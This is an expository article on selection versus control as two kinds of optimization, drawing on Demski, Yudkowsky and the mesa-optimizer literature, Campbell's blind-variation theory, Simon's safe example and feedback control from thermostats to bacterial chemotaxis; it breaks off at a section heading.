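# Selection and control as two kinds of optimization

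## What selection and control are, and why they were separated

Writers on artificial intelligence use the word optimization broadly, for any process that brings about outcomes that rank high by some standard and would be unlikely without the process. Examples include route-planning software, natural selection, the training of a neural network and the guidance system of a missile. Selection and control are two kinds of optimization. A selection process produces or lists candidates, evaluates them and keeps the best. A control process steers one actual course of events toward a target, usually by measuring the current state and correcting it.

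Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed this division in *Selection vs Control* (2019), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. He thought that people made mistakes by conflating the two. He explained the division with two central cases and several others to compare with them, but had no formal definition.

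### Two prototypes

Demski's model of selection is simulated annealing, a standard method for problems with too many possible answers to check one by one. Suppose a delivery firm wants the shortest route through forty addresses. A van could visit them in about 8 × 10^47 different orders. These orders make up the option space, the set of candidates the process could choose from. The program starts with one order, computes the length of the route, changes the order slightly and computes the length again. It usually keeps the shorter route, but early in the run it also accepts some longer ones to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre route. After millions of rounds, it outputs a single route. The route's length is the objective, meaning the quantity by which outcomes are scored, whether or not the system itself represents it.

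The program can construct any candidate in the option space and get a score for it directly. The score does not depend on which candidates came before, and only the final output counts. A terrible route in round 300 wastes only a little computing time, because no van has left the depot. Selection carried out this way by an algorithm is usually called search.

The main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. Its sensors detect the direction of a heat source, and its guidance system uses the reading to set the fins. Measurements of the current state that help to decide the next action are called feedback, and the missile gets them throughout its flight. It has only one trajectory, a complete sequence of states and actions through time, so it cannot fly one path, note how far it missed, and go back to try another. Every action changes what is possible next. A hard turn in the wrong direction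 slows the missile and may put the target permanently out of reach. The full result is known only when it is too late to change, so the missile depends on partial readings that happen to indicate how to do better.

### Yudkowsky's measure and Demski's complaint

Both prototypes fit an older account of optimization, but they fit it differently, and this was Demski's complaint. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had suggested in *Optimization* (2008) that one could measure the power of an optimizing process by the smallness of the target it hits. Take all the possible outcomes and rank them by the preferences of the process. Count those that are at least as good as the outcome that came about, and divide by the number of all outcomes. The smaller this share, the more powerful the process. To get a convenient number, take the logarithm to base 2 and change the sign:

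optimization power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all outcomes)

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a process reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the target is one quarter of the outcomes, which makes 2 bits. Each further bit halves the target, and a one-in-a-million result makes about 20 bits. If the outcomes form a continuum, they cannot be counted, and the calculation needs a measure, which is a rule that assigns a weight to each region of the space. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky interpreted the number of bits as a degree of surprise, meaning how improbable a result this good would be without an optimizer.

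The formula uses only a ranking and a weighting of outcomes, so it doesn't depend on how the process operates. The ranking has to be chosen with some care. Suppose thirty coin tosses give a jumbled string of heads and tails. The result reflects 30 bits of optimization if a mind wanted exactly that string and brought it about, and none otherwise. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky attributed a preference to a system only when knowing the preference shortens the description of later observations.

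Both ingredients are clear for the route planner. The forty addresses determine the possible orders, and the program contains the formula for length. Anyone can check how good the printed route is by drawing a million orders at random and counting how many are at least as short. The space of possibilities is actual, in that the process could produce any member of it and often produces a great many.

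The missile flies only once, so measuring how small a target it hit means comparing that flight with others that never took place. Someone has to choose a baseline, which is what would have happened without the optimizing process. Suppose that a missile with locked fins would hit once in 16 launches, and a missile whose fins moved at random once in 1,024. The same hit then counts for 4 bits against locked fins and 10 bits against random ones, and nothing in the flight itself settles which comparison is right. Engineers can estimate these rates well by launching a hundred test missiles or simulating a million, but only after they have chosen what to compare. The objective may be uncertain too, since a controller need not contain any representation of what it steers toward. An observer can score it against several objectives, and Demski notes that there is no correct one to pick. He calls the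 situation fairly objective for selection and very subjective for control.

Demski already knew a more general form of this difficulty from his work with his colleague Scott Garrabrant. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents, Alexei, who is outside the world he acts on, and Emmy, who is inside hers. Alexei plays a video game. The game is a function that turns button presses into pictures on a screen, and he does well by finding the input with the best output. This is written arg max f(a), the action a for which the score f(a) is greatest. Emmy has no function to query. She takes one action, and it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than others that never occur. If she can foresee her own choice, ordinary conditional probabilities are also undefined for the actions she is certain not to take. The probability of a result B given an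 action A is P(A and B) divided by P(A), which for those actions is zero divided by zero. A theory that treats Emmy's problem as if it were Alexei's assumes these difficulties away. Alexei is in much the same position as the route planner, and Emmy is in much the same position as the missile.

### A definition that requires search

The immediate prompt for Demski's essay was *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when a trained neural network is itself an optimizer. The first part appeared on LessWrong on 31 May 2019, and Demski responded on 2 June.

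Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Planning programs qualify, and so do learning algorithms, which search through possible settings of a network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour). An image classifier generally does not qualify, because it performs no optimization of its own, even though training has optimized it to make few errors. When training does produce a network that searches for options scoring high on an objective it represents, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and the training algorithm the base optimizer.

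Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves, so of two systems with the same behaviour, one can be an optimizer and the other not. The paper also shows why behaviour alone is a poor test. Any object, even a brick, can be described as perfectly pursuing some objective, such as one that equals 1 if the brick does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, but such an objective is useless for predicting anything.

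The drawback of the definition is that it excludes thermostats, along with everything else that steers without comparing options. An ordinary thermostat partly meets the second condition because it stores its target temperature, but it fails the first because it never compares courses of action. A later essay, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), draws the same boundary. It equates search with Demski's selection, treats a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, and gives the thermostat as the central example of something that is not search.

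Demski did not think the restriction was obviously right, and Hubinger and colleagues were also cautious about it. They worried about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective at all. In a footnote, they acknowledged that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

### From the bottle cap to the chess program

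Demski gave five examples to show how much lies between an inert object and a system that searches. The first is a bottle cap, which Hubinger and colleagues also use as an example of something that does not optimize. It keeps the water in, possibly very well, but it has almost no sensors or actuators and behaves entirely predictably. The optimization happened when a designer looked through possible shapes and found one that holds water. Yudkowsky's safeguard also excludes the bottle cap, since describing what it wants adds nothing to describing it as a rigid lid.

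A thermostat has a sensor, an actuator and a policy, which is a rule that maps what a system has observed to its next action. The rule may be as simple as "below 19 degrees, heater on; above 21, heater off". Real thermostats store the target temperature in one identifiable place, but Demski points out that this is not essential. A device with many sensors and actuators, connected in complicated ways, could keep a room's temperature steady even if no single part of it represented the target.

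Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats of that second sort. A plant grows toward light and sends its roots toward water without any apparent representation of a goal. He still sees it as relatively agent-like, because it reaches complicated goals in complicated surroundings. Hubinger and colleagues say that most organisms, including plants, are not trying to achieve anything and only carry out heuristics that evolution selected beforehand. Both descriptions can be true of the same plant, since Hubinger and colleagues describe what goes on inside it and where that came from, while Demski describes what it accomplishes. They disagree about which of these should decide whether something is called an "optimizer".

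A guided missile can also have a world model, an internal representation that predicts what follows from actions. This model may do little more than track the target's location. Demski supposed, without being sure about actual missiles, that the missile then calculates its steering commands from explicit formulae and does not compare alternatives. If so, the missile represents an objective within its model and calculates how to attain it, yet under the 2019 definition it is not an optimizer and has no goal of the relevant kind. The definition may therefore exclude some systems it should include.

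A chess program does both kinds of optimization. In a real game it makes one sequence of moves and cannot take any of them back, so it is a control process. But to choose each move, it evaluates many possible moves independently, which is selection. One can therefore judge the program by the games it wins or by how well it picks out high-scoring moves within its own model of the game. If the model is wrong, the program can do well by the second measure and badly by the first, because its search relies on the model's scores. Demski compares this difference to the one between a map and the territory, and says it is partly why it annoys him when people confuse selection with control.

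The chess program plainly satisfies the definition of an optimizer. Demski thought that things become agent-like somewhere earlier in the series, before search enters. He thought someone might devise a measure of "control power" that would rate bottle caps very low, however well made, and rate thermostat-like systems with elaborate feedback high, even if they did no searching. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he later used the word mesa-controller for a trained model that steers effectively toward an objective, with or without search. The word is more useful in a narrower sense, for a model that steers toward an outcome without searching, since models that search already have a name.

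He did not claim that his distinction was the only correct one, and he ended the essay still somewhat confused about it. The vocabulary has not settled since. LessWrong's entry *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, describes an optimization process as one that searches for actions and plans, but the entry's measure in bits would apply equally well to a process that does not search. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, which Raymond Douglas published the same month, instead separates behaviour that selection has shaped to reach an outcome from behaviour guided by predictions, whether the system's own or its designer's. A thermostat predicts nothing, but it would count as predictive because an engineer designed it.

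Several questions remain open. How do selection and control each produce their results, and what feature, if any, separates them? Is one a special case of the other, or do they only tend to occur together, as in the chess program? Can a single scale compare the strength of a process that keeps the best of many candidates with that of a process that corrects its course? It is also unclear how the distinction applies to the systems that prompted the dispute. Training a neural network might select among models or steer a single one. The resulting networks, and the agents people build from language models, might search through options or react in ways they have learned. If a system can steer powerfully without searching, could its goals become dangerous even if it never searches?

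## How selection works: variation, testing and retention

The American psychologist Donald Campbell thought that all growth of knowledge came from trying out variations and keeping the successful ones. Demski's route planner works in much the same way. Campbell named this pattern "blind variation and selective retention" in 1960. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, he coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974 for the study of knowledge from an evolutionary point of view.

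The kind of process Campbell describes has three parts. First, something produces variations. Second, a criterion sorts them. This criterion stays much the same from one trial to the next, since otherwise one trial would throw out what the last one kept. Third, something preserves or copies the variations that passed, so that later trials can start from them.

Retention is easy to overlook. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, uses business firms to show what happens without it. Firms differ, and bankruptcy removes many of the bad ones. But a successful firm can't copy itself as a bacterium does, and a division it spins off may have none of the qualities that made the parent successful. Branwen thinks this is why the average company, leaving aside gains from new technology, seems little more efficient than it was fifty years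 ago. That is a rough judgement, but the reasoning holds for any population whose members can't pass on what made them succeed.

### What "blind" means

Campbell called a variation blind if whatever produces it has no foreknowledge of whether it will succeed. Many readers, including Dean Keith Simonton, the psychologist who has done most to develop the theory, took "blind" to mean "random". In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022), Simonton withdrew that reading and said he had misrepresented Campbell.

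Blind variation need not be random. A thief who tries a four-digit lock in the order 0000, 0001, 0002 follows a fixed sequence, but the trials are blind because the thief knows no more about 0002 than about any other untried number. Blind variations also need not be equally probable. Some kinds of genetic mutation happen far more often than others, but a mutation does not become more likely in an organism because that organism would benefit from it.

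A process stops being blind when it uses the error in one trial to work out the next. For example, one can find the square root of 2 by starting with a guess, dividing 2 by it, averaging the guess and the result, and repeating with the average as the new guess. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Simonton does not count such procedures as blind, because each step directly reduces the error left by the last. His reasoning would also exclude gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which uses the error to calculate which way to change each weight. Simulated annealing fits Campbell's pattern much better, because the program changes the route before testing whether the change helps.

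### A safe with ten dials

How long blind trial and error takes to find something complicated depends greatly on what one learns from a failed trial. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, showed this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with the example of a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 possible settings. There are 100^10, or 10^20, combinations. Someone who tries them one by one will, on average, go through about half of them, or fifty billion billion, before the safe opens. At one trial a second, this would take about 1.6 trillion years.

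Now suppose that the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting. The thief can turn the first dial until it clicks, leave it there and go on to the second. Each dial takes about 50 trials on average, so all ten take about 500, or a little over eight minutes. The thief hits a target of one in 10^20 with or without the clicks, which is about 66 bits in Yudkowsky's measure, but the clicks reduce the number of trials by a factor of 10^17.

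Clicks shorten the search because the thief can find each dial's setting separately and keep it while working on the next, so the numbers of trials for the ten dials are added instead of multiplied. Without clicks, the thief would have to try every setting of each dial with every combination of the other nine. Coarser feedback shortens the search less. If the safe clicked only when a pair of neighbouring dials was right, each of the five pairs would take about 5,000 trials, and the whole search would take seven hours. If it clicked only when five dials were right together, the search would take more than 300 years.

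Selection becomes cumulative in this way when partial success can be detected and kept. Branwen describes the opposite case, a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its managers make millions of decisions but get a single bit of information about all of them, so nobody can tell which decision caused the bankruptcy. Partial feedback also has to indicate real progress. If a safe's dials clicked at wrong settings, a thief who trusted the clicks would find it harder to open than a silent safe.

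Simon's other illustration concerns two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone interrupts them, whatever they are assembling falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for every part added, Tempus finishes about 44 of every million watches he starts, while Hora completes nine out of ten units. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact count of the parts each man adds gives a ratio nearer 2,000, because Simon's shortcut leaves out most of the time Hora spends on units he completes.

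Simon applied this to evolution, where stable intermediate forms correspond to Hora's units, and to problem solving, where a mathematician keeps a partial result that looks like progress toward a proof. In a footnote, he called the watchmaker example a very conservative estimate of the savings and warned that the safe example might exaggerate them, since it assumes that all arrangements are equally probable. Real problems also seldom divide so neatly. In many of them, the right setting of one dial depends on the settings of the others, so a dial that clicked at its correct setting may be wrong once another dial is turned.

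He concluded that selectivity always comes from some kind of environmental feedback, either during the current attempt or from earlier experience with similar problems. Feedback alone therefore does not distinguish control from selection. The thief listens for clicks much as the missile detects heat, though unlike the missile, the thief can undo a turn without losing anything.

### Cheaper substitutes for trying things out

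People and animals rarely try things as blindly as the thief with the silent safe. Campbell explained this with what he called vicarious selectors, which stand in for direct testing in the environment. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of cybernetics and systems theory, an organism that has retained useful knowledge can check new trials against it before the environment can eliminate them.

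An animal without eyes that is searching for a gap in a fence has to walk into the fence repeatedly until it gets through. An animal that can see can look along the fence instead, which takes almost no energy and carries almost no risk of injury. If it remembers the fence from yesterday, it doesn't even need to look. A human can also imagine several ways over and reject the dangerous ones without trying them. Gary Cziko (1995), who defended Campbell's theory in *Without Miracles*, therefore treats thought as a substitute for trial and error.

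Campbell arranged these substitutes in a nested hierarchy, in which each selector is a product of earlier variation and selection. Natural selection produced the eye, and the animal's own collisions produced its memory of the fence. Selectors can also change, and better ones can replace them. Campbell could therefore admit that much behaviour is guided while holding that the guidance came from past blind trials.

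A substitute is useful only as long as it agrees with the test it replaces. A taste for sweetness once helped animals choose nourishing food, but saccharin also tastes sweet and contains no nourishment. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the same arrangement without reference to Campbell. A slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, tests real results and shapes a fast inner process, such as a brain or a planning department. The inner process learns from far fewer trials but may pursue the wrong thing. Demski's chess program has this weakness when its model of the game is wrong.

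### Natural selection, antibodies and learning

Biological evolution satisfies all three of Campbell's conditions. Mutation and the mixing of genes produce variations, differences in survival and reproduction sort them, and heredity preserves those that remain.

The immune system is nearly as clear a case of selection. The body can make antibodies against molecules that none of its ancestors ever met, because it makes a huge variety of antibodies beforehand and multiplies the ones that happen to fit. Niels Jerne and Macfarlane Burnet proposed this in the 1950s, and immunologists now accept it. Earlier in the century, many immunologists thought that the foreign molecule served as a mould around which an antibody took its shape. The body would then have produced the right antibody directly, with no selection among alternatives, so whether the variation is blind is a question of fact. Each of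 the cells concerned assembles its own receptor from gene segments before it meets an invader. A cell whose receptor binds to the invader divides many times. Its receptor genes mutate rapidly as it does so, and the descendants that bind best go on dividing. Some survive for years as memory cells. The process is cumulative, since later mutations start from a receptor that already fits fairly well.

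Learning from consequences, which psychologists call operant learning, is harder to classify. The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in 1981 that reinforcement selects behaviour as the environment selects organisms. For example, a rat in a cage does various things, and if pressing a lever brings food, the rat presses it more often afterwards.

Hull, Langman and Glenn tried in *A General Account of Selection* (2001) to define selection broadly enough to cover evolution, immunity and operant learning without making the definition empty, which they admitted was far from easy. Their definition requires repeated cycles of replication, variation and interaction with the environment, in which the interaction causes some variants to be copied more than others. Hull and Glenn's later reply to critics, *Multiply concurrent replication* (2005), called evolution and immunity relatively unproblematic by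 this standard but said that operant learning and cultural change "pose more serious problems".

Replication is an obvious difficulty in comparing operant learning to natural selection. A bacterium divides into two bacteria, but a rat's lever press ends, and it is unclear in what sense the next press is a copy of it. Something in the rat's nervous system must carry the change from one press to the next. Leslie (2001), in *Selection in operant learning may fit a general model*, thought that operant learning fits the general account well, but conceded that little was known about its mechanism and that variation within a class of responses needed more study. Carsta Simon and Dag Hessen, in *Selection as a Domain-general Evolutionary Process*, defend the comparison, arguing that the word "learning" alone explains too little about how behaviour arises.

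The variations may also not be entirely blind. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated Skinner's "superstition" experiment, in which pigeons receive food at intervals whatever they do. The birds settled into two kinds of behaviour, one just after the food arrived and another that began toward the end of the interval and lasted until the next delivery. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that one set of principles explains why an animal produces behaviour appropriate to a situation before any reinforcement, and another explains how reinforcement then eliminates some of it. On this view, reinforcement selects among behaviours that already suit the situation. This is consistent with Campbell's hierarchy, since evolution could have prepared the pigeon to respond in these ways.

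The rat also tries its candidates one after another during its life, whereas a population of bacteria tries many at once. Simonton counts both arrangements as selection. The rat can try actions in sequence because the cage stays much the same after each failure, so a useless action does little harm and leaves the other options open. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby's homeostat was a machine that similarly tried one setting after another until its readings became stable.

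### Creative thought and the charge that guesses are directed

Campbell's most disputed claim was that creative thinking also depends on blind variation. The philosopher Paul Thagard objected from 1980 onwards that scientists do not form hypotheses blindly. They look for explanations of a particular puzzle, start from what they know, and never consider most possible ideas. A modern chemist puzzled by a reaction will not propose phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies released.

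Simonton's answer was to treat blindness as a matter of degree. He describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p, is the probability that the idea comes to mind at the outset. The second, u, is how useful it turns out to be, and the third, v, is how well the thinker knew this usefulness beforehand. He then defines

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

sightedness = p × u × v

blindness = 1 − v

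When a mathematician solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula, p, u and v all equal 1, so the idea is perfectly sighted and has no creativity. An idea with p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5 scores 0.25 for both creativity and sightedness, so it can be guided and still partly blind. When James Watson used molecular models to work out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he knew that one of four available combinations had to fit, but he still had to try them. Simonton gives each combination a v of about 0.25.

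An earlier definition, in Simonton's *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013), used the same three quantities but took blindness to be 1 minus sightedness. Under that formula, phlogiston's usefulness of 0 makes its sightedness 0 and its blindness 1, even though the chemist knows it won't work. The newer formula correctly makes its blindness 0.

This answers the objection that blindness and direction exclude each other, but it also concedes much of Thagard's argument. Campbell's thesis becomes a claim about the usual size of v, a quantity in one person's head that is hard to measure. A more serious problem is that the definition of creativity includes the factor 1 − v, so a highly creative idea must be blind by definition, whatever happens in anyone's mind. Simonton acknowledges that this makes the theory look tautological, and that a critic can reject the theory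 by rejecting the definition.

Simonton therefore looks for support in how people work. If they can't tell in advance which ideas are good, they should produce many useless ones, their ideas should not improve steadily, and they should sometimes return to an idea they had put aside. Pablo Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* show both a surplus of ideas and returns to earlier ones. Simonton would consider the theory refuted for exceptional creativity if highly creative people generally got their best ideas on the first try. He accepts that individual cases such as Picasso's can only illustrate the theory, and that testing it would take a large, representative sample of well-documented creative work.

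### Whether the hierarchy explains too much

Campbell's defenders also answer Thagard by arguing that the chemist's knowledge came from earlier trials. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a short essay in Campbell's tradition, grants that people who tackle a practical problem usually have some expectation of what will work, but postulates that all such knowledge traces back to earlier blind variation and selective retention.

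No example could then count against the theory. A blind process confirms it, and if a process is directed, a defender can attribute the direction to an earlier process that nobody observed. In *Without Miracles*, Cziko raises a related worry that a selection theory of knowledge might be true by definition, like the statement that bachelors are unmarried. He replies that stating the theory as a tautology does not make it false, and that evidence could contradict bolder versions of it. Campbell's claim that the process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements" is one of these bolder versions.

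That reply works for some applications of the theory. The mould theory of antibodies could have been true, in which case Campbell's account of immunity would have been wrong. The reply works less well for the claim about all knowledge, because nobody has specified what a directed process with no blind trials in its past would look like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the evolution of cognitive mechanisms, such as brains and senses, from the evolution of theories. There is excellent evidence that natural selection produced the brain, but it does not follow that the brain arrives at theories by a similar process. Likewise, a calculator does not find sums by trial and error just because its designers discarded many prototypes.

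Campbell's account may not be universal, but it explains how a thing can come to fit its surroundings closely without foresight, as an antibody can fit a molecule that is new to the species. Together with Simon's safe, it also explains why some fits take minutes to find and others would take longer than the age of the universe. It applies wherever existing knowledge runs out, because someone who cannot tell which of several options will work has to test them. It explains much less about a system that already has the knowledge it needs. Engineers may have rejected many designs before settling on a missile's guidance rule, for example, but the missile does not test alternatives in flight.

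## How feedback control works without a list of options

A heater that keeps a room at 20 degrees uses feedback in the same way as a guided missile, but it acts more slowly and its results are easier to calculate.

### One trip round the loop

Suppose the sensor measures 19 degrees. The controller subtracts this from the reference value, the 20 degrees it should maintain, and gets an error of 1 degree. It multiplies the error by a fixed number, the gain, and sends that much extra power to the heater. The room warms, the sensor takes a new measurement, and the loop repeats.

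Each trip around the loop takes one subtraction and one multiplication. The controller compares only the measurement with the reference value. It has no list of other power settings the heater might have had, though an observer could make one and work out what each setting would have done.

Now suppose a cold snap would lower the room by 10 degrees if the heater carried on as before. The loop gain, G, is the number of degrees of warming that the loop eventually produces for each degree of error. If the room settles d degrees too cold, the heater adds G × d degrees of warmth, so d = 10 − G × d, which gives

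d = 10 ÷ (1 + G)

With G = 9, the room ends up 1 degree too cold and the heater makes up the other 9. With G = 99, the shortfall is a tenth of a degree. Lecture notes from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, give the same ratio, 1/(1 + G), for disturbances in general. But the loop gain depends on how fast a disturbance fluctuates, and at some frequencies feedback makes the disturbance larger.

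The controller can correct the temperature without knowing why the room got colder. Calculating the right amount of heat in advance would require knowing the weather, the insulation and whether anyone had opened a window. According to lecture slides from the Technion, high-gain feedback compensates for a disturbance without measuring it and needs no model of the process, provided the loop stays stable.

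### Why engineers cannot simply raise the gain

That proviso matters because measurements are often late. Imagine someone adjusting a shower. Let x be the number of degrees by which the water leaving the tap is too hot. At each step, the person turns the tap far enough to remove a fraction g of the error:

x(t+1) = x(t) − g x(t) = (1 − g) x(t)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − g, so the error shrinks toward zero if g is between 0 and 2. With g = 0.5, an error of 10 degrees becomes 5, then 2.5. With g = 1, it disappears in one step. With g = 1.5, water that is 10 degrees too hot becomes 5 degrees too cold, then 2.5 degrees too hot. If g is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the error before it.

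With a long pipe between the tap and the shower head, the person feels water that left the tap one step earlier, so the rule for the error becomes x(t+1) = x(t) − g x(t−1). If the water has been 10 degrees too hot for two steps and g = 1, the error runs 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10 and repeats forever, because the person keeps correcting errors that are already gone. The loop is now stable only if g is between 0 and 1.

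Matsunaga's *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$* gives the general condition for stability, which earlier mathematicians found. If the measurement is k steps old, g must lie between 0 and 2 cos(kπ/(2k+1)). The upper limit is about 0.62 for a delay of two steps and 0.15 for ten. A controller with old information therefore has to make small corrections, which take longer to remove an error.

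### Removing the last degree

The heater can't remove its last degree of error because it would supply no extra heat if the error were zero. The person in the shower can reach the exact temperature they want because the tap stays where the last turn left it, so its position is the sum of all the corrections so far. Engineers call this integral control, since adding up a quantity over time is integration.

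Suppose the heater also has a running total that sets how much extra warmth it supplies. Every ten minutes, the controller adds half the current error to this total. If the room responds fully within each interval, the error falls from 10 degrees to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, while the total rises to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. As the error approaches zero, the total levels off at 10, where the extra warmth exactly replaces what the cold snap takes away.

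Lecture slides from Lund University prove by contradiction that no error remains once the system settles. If some error remained, the running total of the error would keep changing, and so would the heating, so the system would not have settled. The argument also works for nonlinear processes, but only if the loop settles. Stanford University's *Integral action* explains the result in terms of gain. Integration makes the loop gain G infinite for constant signals, so 1/(1 + G) becomes zero. The drawback is a slower response, according to GlobalSpec's *Feedback Control of Computing Systems*.

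Most industrial controllers respond to the current error and to a running total of past error, and often to how fast the error is changing. This is called PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. Someone has to choose the gains, by trial or by a calculation such as the linear-quadratic regulator, but the finished controller only adds and multiplies.

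### How bacteria find food

The heater stores its reference value as a number. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* stores neither a location nor a desired concentration of food, but it finds places with more food through chemotaxis, which is movement along a chemical gradient.

*A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) describes how a bacterium responds to changes in chemical concentration. The cell runs, swimming fairly straight for about a second, then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a new, more or less random direction. It is too small and moves too fast to compare the concentration at its front with that at its back, so it compares the average over the past second with the average over the three seconds before that. If the concentration has risen, the cell delays its next tumble; if it has fallen, the timing of the tumble doesn't change.

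Good runs therefore last longer than bad ones, and the cell drifts toward the food. In Berg's simulations of 100 cells for ten minutes each, the drift was 1.7 micrometres per second, about 8% of swimming speed. The cell could not hold a straight course even if it had one, because collisions with water molecules can turn it by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds.

A 1974 experiment that Berg recounts shows how little information the cell has. He and a colleague used an enzyme to produce an attractant evenly throughout a solution. The concentration rose everywhere at once, so no direction was better than any other. Runs in every direction got longer.

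The cell's reference value is a rate of tumbling. When the concentration rises and then stays constant, the cell tumbles less at first and returns to its usual rate over the next few minutes. *Biochemical integral feedback control* (2025) explains that *E. coli* does this by integral control, with methyl groups on its receptors as the chemical record. *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) showed that a leading model of the chemical network has integral control in its structure. This would explain why the cell returns to its usual rate so precisely even when the amounts of the proteins involved vary greatly.

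Because the response to any constant concentration fades, only changes in concentration affect the tumbling. No part of the bacterium represents "more food" as a target, although an observer would say that it is looking for food. In this respect the bacterium resembles Demski's imagined thermostat with no stored target.

### What two theorems prove about models

The bacterium seems to need very little knowledge of its surroundings, yet two theorems from the 1970s appear to show that good controllers must contain models. The first is the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham proved for linear systems in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975). It concerns regulators that eliminate the error completely, even after small changes in the system. Such a regulator must have feedback from the variable it regulates, and the feedback loop must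 contain a model of the dynamics that generate the disturbances and any moving reference value.

In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) states the principle using only sets and functions, which makes the reasoning easier to follow. When the error is zero, the controller gets no new information from feedback. The disturbance is still there, so the controller has to keep counteracting it correctly by itself, and it can do so only if its internal state changes in step with the disturbance. During a steady cold snap, the internal state has to stay constant, as the heater's running total does. If the outdoor temperature rises and falls in a daily cycle, the controller needs a part that oscillates every 24 hours.

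The "model" can therefore be a single stored number. It reproduces the pattern of the disturbance, but it does not have to describe the room or predict what different amounts of heating would do. A controller that tolerates a small error does not need even this model. Wonham notes that feedback alone can reduce the final error, though only with a high gain.

For the second theorem, Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lower the less the outcomes vary. An optimal regulator minimizes this entropy. Suppose that in some state of the system, a regulator sometimes took one action and sometimes another, with different outcomes. Taking the action with the more common outcome more often would lower the entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. All the actions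 an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore have the same outcome, and it could use just one of them without doing any worse. The simplest optimal regulator thus has one fixed response to each state.

That is all "model" means in this theorem. A table that lists "heater on" for cold and "heater off" for warm counts as a model if it is optimal. A regulator that always does the same thing also counts if no other would do better. Low entropy does not guarantee good outcomes, since the temperature of a room that is always at freezing point has zero entropy.

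Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment. They use "model" in a weak sense, so their conclusion gives no reason to expect a world model that predicts the results of actions, let alone a search through those predictions. They also say that looking for the best regulator amounts to searching among mappings from states to responses. A designer or evolution can do that search, and the regulator then only applies the mapping.

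### Where feedback fails

Conant and Ashby consider feedback inferior to control that responds to the cause of a disturbance, because feedback responds only after something has gone wrong. When icy air blows past a cow, the cow's skin senses the cold and its body produces more heat before its blood has cooled. A thermometer in its brain would show the temperature rising without falling first. Responding to causes requires sensing them and knowing what they will do, so the cow's brain also keeps a feedback mechanism in reserve for disturbances that go uncorrected. Both methods rely on measurement. In *Control Mechanisms*, Bich and Bechtel (2022) consider measurement the distinguishing feature of a control mechanism.

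An actuator can also reach its limit. If the heater can add at most 6 degrees, a 10-degree cold snap leaves the room at least 4 degrees too cold, however high the gain. Integral control can make matters worse, because the running total keeps growing during the cold snap and then overheats the room. Bacteria have a similar weakness. Berg reports that a sudden large change in concentration drives the tumbling response to its limit within about 0.2 seconds and can keep it there for several minutes, during which the cell can't sense gradients. In the wild, diffusion smooths out such sudden changes.

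A controller also cannot correct what it does not measure, so a heating system with its only thermometer in the hall cannot correct for a cold bedroom. Measurement errors affect the result too. A loop gain of 9 cuts the effect of disturbances to a tenth but passes on nine tenths of the sensor's error, so a thermometer that reads 1 degree too high leaves the room 0.9 degrees too cold.

Some processes first respond in the wrong direction, which limits the controller's gain much as delay does. In an example from Schuster's *Multivariable Robust Control* (2023), the loop becomes unstable if the controller's gain exceeds 5/2. At that limit the loop gain for constant signals is 7.5, so a controller that responds only to the current error always leaves more than a tenth of a constant error uncorrected.

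Traps are even harder for a feedback controller to handle. A robot that always moves toward a lamp will get stuck in a dead end that faces the lamp, because the only way out leads away from it. A higher gain only pushes the robot harder against the wall. To get out, the robot has to plan a route or move randomly, as *E. coli* does when it tumbles.

### Controllers that change their own settings by trial

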